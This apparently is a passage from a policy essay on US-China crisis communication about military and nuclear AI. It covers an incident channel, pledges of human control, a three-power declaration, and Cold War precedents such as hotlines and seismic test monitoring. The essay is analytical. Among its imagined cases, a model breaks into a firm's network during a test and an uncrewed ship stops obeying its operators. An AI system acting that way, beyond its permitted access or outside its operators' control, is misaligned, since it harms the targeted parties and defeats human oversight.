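The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement listed the events the United States and the Soviet Union had to report. Washington and Beijing have published nothing as specific about the AI channel. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that it was still unclear from public statements who would staff the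 channel or what would happen after an alert.

Four imaginary cases show how much is missing:

- An American company's model breaks into a Chinese firm's network during a test.
- A Chinese uncrewed ship stops obeying its operators near an American base.
- Software in a missile warning centre reports an attack, and officers suspect a fault.
- A fabricated recording of a general ordering an attack spreads online.

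Bessent has said that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. The first case fits that description best, and it resembles the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026. The third is the most dangerous and the hardest for a government to admit, and it might not involve what a treasury secretary would call a "model". The fabricated recording might come from software that neither government can trace, so neither would have a clear duty to report it.

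In the first case, the government would also have to learn of the problem before it could warn anyone. The Soviet Union and the United States owned all the missiles they had to report on in 1971, but private companies run most of the models that could cause an AI incident. A useful agreement would therefore need a domestic rule requiring companies to report incidents to their government within hours.

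Staffing matters for the same reason. The AI channel could have officers on duty around the clock, as the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers do, or it could consist only of a phone number at each of two finance ministries.

### Whether the November round took place

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the plan on 10 November, in a speech in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. He confirmed that they had agreed to set up the direct channel and warned against illusions about how far their interests coincided. In the reported remarks,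 he did not mention nuclear weapons.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account covers trade, drugs, online fraud and Taiwan, but does not mention a round of AI talks or the incident channel. Five days later, Abiri (2026) still wrote in the Chinese outlet Caixin that the next dialogue was set for November.

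There is no clear public sign that the November round took place. Officials may have met quietly, or both governments may have decided that the leaders' conversation counted as the round. If they did hold a round, they announced no thresholds, staff or nuclear role for the channel. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December, which gave their officials another deadline.

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that superintelligence "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (quoted in Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

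If Bessent described the understanding correctly, it is broader than the Lima statement because it covers conventional war as well. It is also looser, because it requires only that humans be "involved", which is less than control, and bans autonomy only for "major" actions. A nuclear launch is certainly major, but an AI system that selects mobile launchers to attack might not count as taking an action at all. A week later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Chinese account includes only a general remark by Xi about human control, and does not present it as something the two leaders agreed.

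### The three-power statement of 19 November

Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen on the same day, and the three presidents issued a short declaration. Three of the four points in Xinhua's text, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and limits on the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the presidents reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say their countries will hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

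The declaration does not mention AI, nuclear command, warning systems or human control. Its only new nuclear commitment is to talk, and it does not specify when, at what level or about which risks. Any of the three governments could propose AI as a topic, and either of the others could decline without violating that commitment.

Reagan and Gorbachev first agreed on the sentence about nuclear war in 1985. The five nuclear states in the NPT repeated it on 3 January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began to hint at nuclear use. Britain and France joined the 2022 statement but were not in Shenzhen. Global News' *Trump, Xi and Putin reach agreements on oil and nuclear risks* (2026) notes that the new declaration did not mention the wars in Ukraine or Iran and that the leaders took no questions.

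The promise to talk may still matter. China refuses to negotiate on numbers of weapons, but it could join a dialogue on risks without accepting a limit. A three-way version of the Lima statement would not require any country to give up weapons, and only Russia would be making a new commitment, since the United States and China have already agreed to the statement.

### What the governments want

The United States has been promising human control the longest and has also said the most about using AI. Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission of analysing large streams of data. Washington considers this consistent with its promise, which covers who controls the decision and not how much software supports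 it. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Under Trump, Washington judges any limit partly by its effect on the competition with China, and it prefers deals with individual rivals to UN rules.

China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage strategic stability. Lonergan adds that Beijing also sees AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, so "human control" has a domestic meaning there that it lacks in Washington. In September, a foreign ministry spokesman was asked whether the dialogue with the United States was a sufficient framework for governing AI. He said that the UN should be the main channel and that China was willing to continue the bilateral talks as well, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China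 can therefore present itself as a supporter of global rules while settling practical matters with the country whose AI worries it most. It has accepted human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it has not publicly accepted the wider Western wording, which also covers the information behind that decision.

Russia has joined none of the AI pledges. Under its published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, the president decides on nuclear use, which is close to the Lima sentence but does not mention AI. Moscow may see little reason to go beyond this while it is fighting in Ukraine and rumours about its Perimeter system make its threats more believable. It also tends to treat military AI as part of a larger dispute over Western conventional forces and missile defence, and would probably want concessions in return for a pledge.

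States without nuclear weapons disagree among themselves. The Netherlands and South Korea, both American allies, have worked for practical standards that armed forces could adopt now. Mexico and Austria support the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright, and they regard human control as at best a temporary protection. Some supporters of the ban fear that a rule for using AI responsibly in nuclear command would make the weapons look more acceptable. That is why the Seoul text includes a clause about a world free of nuclear weapons, and why the UN resolution's call for human control applies only until the weapons are gone.

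## Should the measures be built before a crisis?

Neither the promises of human control nor the US-Chinese incident channel came with a timetable for putting them into practice. The American and Chinese specialists who proposed safeguards for military AI in September 2026 warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing with minutes to decide whether the other had attacked (AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). That is too little time to set up a channel and agree on what its messages mean. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two capitals need "a habit of talking" before a crisis.

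The case for starting early rests on four claims:

- The tools take years to build.
- The people who use them need practice.
- A proposal made during a crisis looks like a trick.
- Governments can change AI systems more easily before putting them into service.

The opposite view is that governments sign agreements when they are frightened. One speaker at a conference used the Cuban missile crisis to argue that progress often comes out of periods of intense difficulty, according to a report by RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. If so, diplomats who promote new measures in calm years may be wasting their time.

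### Twenty years of seismic tests

If a serious crisis has a 5 per cent chance of starting in any year, the chance that one starts before a tool is ready is 1 − 0.95^T, where T is the number of years the tool takes. That chance is about 3 per cent for the hotline, which took eight months to agree, 23 per cent for a tool that takes five years, and 64 per cent for one that takes twenty. The argument for starting early is therefore strong only for tools that take years.

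The system for monitoring nuclear tests took a long time to develop. Underground explosions, like earthquakes, send out seismic waves that distant stations can record. In July 1976, before negotiations on a complete test ban had begun, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to specify a monitoring system. Dahlman (2013), the group's former chairman, recalls in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear* that it met for four weeks a year for the next 20 years. By 1978 the group had settled on a basic design of more than 50 stations, a way to exchange their data, and international centres to process it. It then ran three large tests of the system.

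| Start | Who took part | How the system worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Stations reported measurements taken from their recordings to centres in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1991 | About as many | Some stations sent digital data, and a fourth centre opened in Canberra |
| 1995 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Primary stations sent data continuously to a single centre, which could ask the others for more |

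This was possible because earthquakes gave the scientists a steady supply of harmless events to practise on, so no country had to explode a bomb or reveal a secret. Taking part also did not commit any government to negotiate. A 1991 report to the Conference on Disarmament lists experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan among the contributors.

Countries finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. That year, Ringdal (1996) judged seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four detection methods, largely because of the expert group. The other methods detect underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Dahlman notes that the techniques for detecting low-pitched sound and radioactive gases were still at a very early stage. Negotiators included them anyway, so they did not need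 finished tools to agree on the treaty.

The network later detected all six North Korean nuclear tests. The treaty has still not entered into force, and the CTBTO Youth Group (2026) describes the organisation that runs the network as preparing for when it does.

### What happened at the test sites

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from distant recordings, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada. Hot rock under Nevada absorbs seismic waves, so the same explosion looks larger almost anywhere else. The formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965 at 300 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, recount that the US government corrected for only about half the difference,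 then spent most of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

Stations inside the Soviet Union could reduce the error in estimating an explosion's size because they would also record types of wave that are harder to measure from far away. If each type gives the size to within a factor of 2, and the errors are independent, three types together give it to within a factor of about 1.5 (2^(1/√3)).

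On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around each country's main nuclear test site. By November its scientists had been recording for some months at three places near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. The group's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million. The Reagan administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the planned sites in Nevada unless they also watched a demonstration of its preferred method for monitoring tests.

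That method, called CORRTEX, used a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and how fast it shortened indicated the size of the explosion. In 1988 each government let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. At the Nevada explosion, CORRTEX reportedly gave a reading of 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit. Distant Soviet seismic stations, using the method American officials had called unreliable, gave a reading of 140. The results undermined the case against seismic monitoring, but they did not show that the United States had cheated, because the difference was within CORRTEX's margin of error.

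The two governments agreed on new verification rules for the 1974 treaty, and the US Senate approved the treaty in September 1990. A private agreement and one pair of official experiments had helped to produce usable rules in about four years.

But van der Vink and Paine conclude that verification was never the main obstacle to a complete ban. Several American administrations wanted to keep testing. In 1987 members of Congress proposed putting 12 official stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no data from Soviet territory. A former Pentagon official wrote the next year that the more time negotiators spent on monitoring techniques irrelevant to a ban, the easier it would be to resist one.

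A government that dislikes limits on military AI could similarly delay them by asking for another decade of research into verification. The expert group's preparation could not start formal negotiations on the test ban, but it probably helped once politics changed, since the negotiations took less than three years.

### Tools that followed a scare

Several of the best-known measures came after something had gone wrong.

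| Tool | Preceding crisis | Years to build | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet hotline | Cuba, 1962 | Less than 1 | Wars of 1967 and 1973 |
| Incidents at Sea agreement | Naval collisions from 1967 | 4, from the American proposal | Annual reviews and many complaints |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Tensions of the early 1980s | About 5, from the senators' first work on the idea | Tens of thousands of notices |
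| Stockholm inspections | No single one | 3 | Inspection near Minsk in 1987, then many others |
| Joint Data Exchange Center | Norwegian rocket, 1995 | 5 to sign, never opened | None |
| US-China defence telephone line | Air collision, 2001 | 7 | Test calls, but not the 2023 balloon crisis |
| Seismic monitoring | None | 20 | North Korean tests |
| Test-site experiments | None | 2 | Verification rules of 1990 |
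| Zero-knowledge warhead check | None | 12 so far | None |

The United States proposed rapid communications between heads of government in Geneva in April 1962, six months before the Cuban missile crisis, although the hotline looks like the best argument for waiting because it was agreed faster than any other measure. The US Navy had likewise asked for talks on incidents at sea more than two years before the Soviet Union accepted. In both cases a scare helped turn an existing proposal into an agreement. The warning-data centre, which the governments worked out after the 1995 rocket, went much worse.

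This table is small and easy to read too much into. If serious scares arrive at random about once every three years, roughly the Cold War rate, about half of all agreements would have one in the preceding two years by chance. The table also leaves out crises that produced no agreement, such as the false alarm of November 1979, after which the two governments exchanged angry letters and the Americans repaired their own computers. Historians also remember successful tools better than abandoned proposals, whether those tools and proposals came before or after a crisis.

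The most serious bias is that every crisis in the table ended without nuclear war. Waiting for a scare to build the measures looks good in this record because governments survived all their scares, but it gives no protection during the first one.

Political change may explain the timing of agreements better than crises do. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although there were many crises in that decade. CISAC's *Enemies in Agreement* summarises a book by Jane Vaynman, which argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Governments that had relied on informal understandings then sign lightly monitored agreements, while those that expect deception accept the risks of intensive verification. Gorbachev's rise fits the second pattern. Nobody can schedule a political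 opening or a crisis, and an opening may be short, so tools prepared in advance are useful in either case.

### The calls China did not take

A communication channel does not guarantee that the other side will answer. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days, according to War on the Rocks.

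On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter hit an American surveillance plane, which made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, told The Wire China that the foreign ministry was not accepting calls from his embassy. Officials received him almost 12 hours after the collision. President Bush tried 12 times to reach President Jiang Zemin without success, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*.

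Much of the delay seemed organisational to Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who worked on the case and was interviewed for ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections. It was a Sunday, and he later heard that most senior Chinese leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. China apparently had no equivalent of the State Department's round-the-clock operations centre. The foreign ministry promised access to the crew, but the military delayed it. When Jiang left for Latin America, the talks almost stopped. The crew went home after 11 days.

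In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. When American officials called the Chinese side, "No one answered. It just rang," a former Pentagon adviser told Fortune (2023). The two sides did not talk until about 24 hours later. In February 2023 the Chinese military refused Lloyd Austin's call about the balloon, then said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

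Practice could have prevented some of the trouble in 2001. A duty officer with authority to speak for both the foreign ministry and the military might have answered within the hour. Practice would have done little in 2023, when China chose not to answer. David Sedney, who negotiated the defence line for the Pentagon, said that Chinese staff answered American test calls and accepted holiday greetings, according to Setopati. The staff knew how to use the telephone but did not have permission to discuss anything sensitive.

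Useful practice would therefore have to include the people who give that permission. The two sides could rehearse an invented incident every few months, under a rule that lets the duty officer confirm basic facts before asking anyone. Zhou, in *US and China should learn from the Cold War*, saw some progress in October 2020, when defence officials from the two countries first met to discuss "crisis" instead of just "accidents", but the call in 2023 still went unanswered.

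### Seat belts for speeding drivers

Chinese officials and scholars have compared crisis rules to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. They see American ships and aircraft near China as the danger, and think a reliable way to contain accidents would make Washington more willing to send them. RSIS (2023) adds that Beijing may regard answering a call during a crisis as losing the initiative or giving in too early, especially if it blames Washington for the crisis.

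The worry that a hotline could encourage more close flights makes sense. Suppose American aircraft make 1,000 close flights a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, and that one collision in ten leads to fighting. The chance of fighting is then about 1 per cent a year. A good hotline might halve the chance that a collision leads to fighting. But if the United States responded by doubling the flights, the risk would return to 1 per cent, and China would have twice as many flights near its coast.

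There is little evidence that the Soviet-American naval agreement had this effect, though the incident figures are too poor to rule it out. The objection also doesn't apply equally to every measure. An agreement on drones might tempt a navy to send them closer and blame the software if something went wrong, but a promise to report a fault in missile-warning software gives nobody a reason to want more faults. China might find that promise easier to accept, but it involves admitting a weakness to the country China most fears.

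Proposals made in a crisis often look like tricks, but so do proposals made in calm periods. Khrushchev treated Open Skies as espionage in 1955, and in 2026 a Chinese newspaper raised the same suspicion about longer notice of missile tests. The months after a crisis may be a better time than either. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both suffered from slow messages during the Cuban missile crisis, so a faster line would clearly help both. Beijing, by contrast, may have concluded from the 2001 crisis that delay did it little harm.

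### How far the Cold War is a guide

In November 2026 Lonergan suggested judging the US-Chinese AI channel as a confidence-building measure, because it doesn't limit AI and has no verification or enforcement. She thinks Cold War experience helps somewhat in assessing its prospects, but that both the politics and the technology bring new problems and opportunities.

The comparison with the 1960s is strongest on motives. Washington and Moscow competed fiercely then but still wanted to avoid a war by mistake, and Lonergan finds the same two motives in Washington and Beijing today. The comparison also gives a sensible standard for success, because the hotline was worth having even though it did not end the rivalry.

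The Cold War record is a limited guide to how the measures would operate. The Soviet Union generally used its channels with the United States, sometimes to make threats, while China has repeatedly left calls unanswered. Unlike a dangerous manoeuvre at sea, an AI fault may be invisible to the other country, and even the system's owner may not understand it. Private companies own many of these systems. Beijing's concern for Communist Party rule may also lead its officials to consider information about a failure too politically sensitive to share.

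### Why governments wait to make rules

States seldom restrict a weapon before somebody has it. In *Controlling Tomorrow*, a working paper revised in May 2026, Canfil (2019) blames secrecy and finds the inability to foresee harm an incomplete explanation. States hide new technology so that others cannot copy it. But rivals hide their progress too, so the leading state cannot tell how soon they will catch up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in service.

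Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Compared with a mutual ban, country A would gain 10 from keeping its lead in some military use of AI and lose 5 if its rival caught up. A prefers a ban only if it thinks the rival has more than a two in three chance of catching up. The rival is close to success but conceals it, so A puts the chance at one in three and waits. Once the rival deploys its system, A regrets waiting, but a ban would now require both countries to give up a working system.

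Canfil expects early controls only from unusually farsighted states that suspect their lead will be short. The evidence is a dataset of early agreements since 1850 and two case studies, one on weather weapons and one on systems for launching weapons from the deep sea. Countries banned nuclear weapons on the seabed in 1971 and hostile weather modification in 1977. Neither technology had become central to any country's defence, which must have made both easier to give up.

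The theory explains the lack of limits on AI surveillance better than the lack of agreements on reporting faults. A lead in finding enemy missiles is valuable only while the enemy lacks the same ability. But nobody benefits from a monopoly on reliable missile warning, because a rival's false alarm could kill both populations. Lonergan quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the AI channel was meant to move the two countries "from opaque to more transparency". If it did, it might reduce the uncertainty that Canfil blames for the delay.

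Governments also fear setting rules too early. Singer (2026) warns in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain* that agreeing only on today's issues could lock both countries into a policy that becomes obsolete, though he considers doing nothing even worse. Lawfare similarly argues that measures cannot depend on capabilities that will matter for only a few months.

Perry World House considers these obstacles real but "frequently overstated". An agreement has to keep up with the AI that armed forces are using, which changes over years rather than months because they adopt new technology slowly. Standards and testing practices for commercial AI are also partly public, so diplomats can cite them more easily than secret military ones.

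That argument is convincing for launch equipment and warning sensors, which governments replace over decades, but less so for the software that analysts use. A chatbot can spread through a headquarters in weeks. Agahi reports that American forces used AI in the 2026 war with Iran to analyse intelligence and identify targets much faster. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, add that the leading AI companies can alter global security faster than governments can design regulations.

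The wording of a rule matters as much as its date. SALT I counted missile launchers, not warheads, just as the United States and the Soviet Union were learning to put several warheads on each missile. The 1971 Accidents Measures Agreement requires the two countries to report alarming signs on a warning system, however the system works, so it would still cover many AI faults. Canfil's *Convergent Flexibility* studies how lawyers apply existing rules to new technology, with novichok nerve agents as one case. The Chemical Weapons Convention did not list novichoks until after the 2018 poisoning in Salisbury, England, but it already banned using any toxic chemical as a weapon.

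### Which systems are still easy to change

As Agahi points out, the United States is modernising its nuclear command, control and communications. Design decisions that will last for decades are therefore still open. This is the best evidence that early work matters, but it applies to some parts of the system much more than others.

The choice of model can wait, because engineers can replace a model with a software update. They would find it much harder to separate satellite and radar data again after ten years of sending both through one program, or to add a one-way link to a launch console that many other machines depend on. And if a warning system does not store the raw sensor data behind each assessment, nobody can later work out why it raised an alarm. A government needs to make these choices about data, links and records before deployment, and it can make them without asking a rival.

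### What can start now

Brookings distinguishes measures that make an AI-related military crisis less likely from those that limit the damage if one happens. Measures that limit damage generally need less agreement about what AI is, because a duty officer can report a false alarm without an agreed definition of "autonomous". Some work on prevention can also start at once.

| Area | Can start now | Has to wait for agreed definitions |
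|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Duty officers, rehearsals and a short provisional list of events | A binding threshold for an "AI incident" |
| Warning and command systems | Separate sensor paths, stored raw data and fail-safe reviews | Limits on which tasks AI may perform |
| Uncrewed craft | A signal for lost control and an early report to the other navy | Rules that apply only to "autonomous" craft |
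| Verification | Joint tests on mock equipment | Inspections of real command posts |

Xiao, a Chinese scholar replying to an American proposal in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, is less optimistic. She argues that confidence-building on AI must first overcome the security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. She also quotes the American author's admission that there is no accepted way to estimate the likelihood of any type of AI crisis. This is a good reason not to bargain over a complete ranking of risks. Two governments can staff a hotline, or list a few events that both would obviously want to hear about, without such a ranking.

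The first measures might cover misuse of AI by terrorists and other non-state groups rather than nuclear forces. CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers such misuse the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Officials could use those cases to practise sending alerts, but they would still have to rehearse a military case, because an officer who readily reports a criminal hacker may refuse to discuss a missile-warning computer.

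AI verification needs something like the seismic experts' group, but that group could practise on earthquakes, and AI has no natural equivalent. A neutral country could build a mock command post with invented data and ordinary computers. One team would hide a link between a model and the launch circuit, and a team of inspectors would try to find it under different levels of access. The organisers could record how often the inspectors succeeded and what else they learned, then use these measurements to replace invented numbers about the trade-off between transparency and security. Technicians could also change the software between visits to see which seals and records revealed the change.

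Dahlman attributes much of the seismic group's success to its formal link to governments, which encouraged states to send experts and pay for stations, and to its long mandate under only two chairmen. An occasional conference on AI would therefore be a poor substitute for a similar group. Governments could agree, as they did for the seismic group, that taking part commits nobody to a treaty. They could also set a date for the AI group to report, so that its research does not become an excuse for delay.
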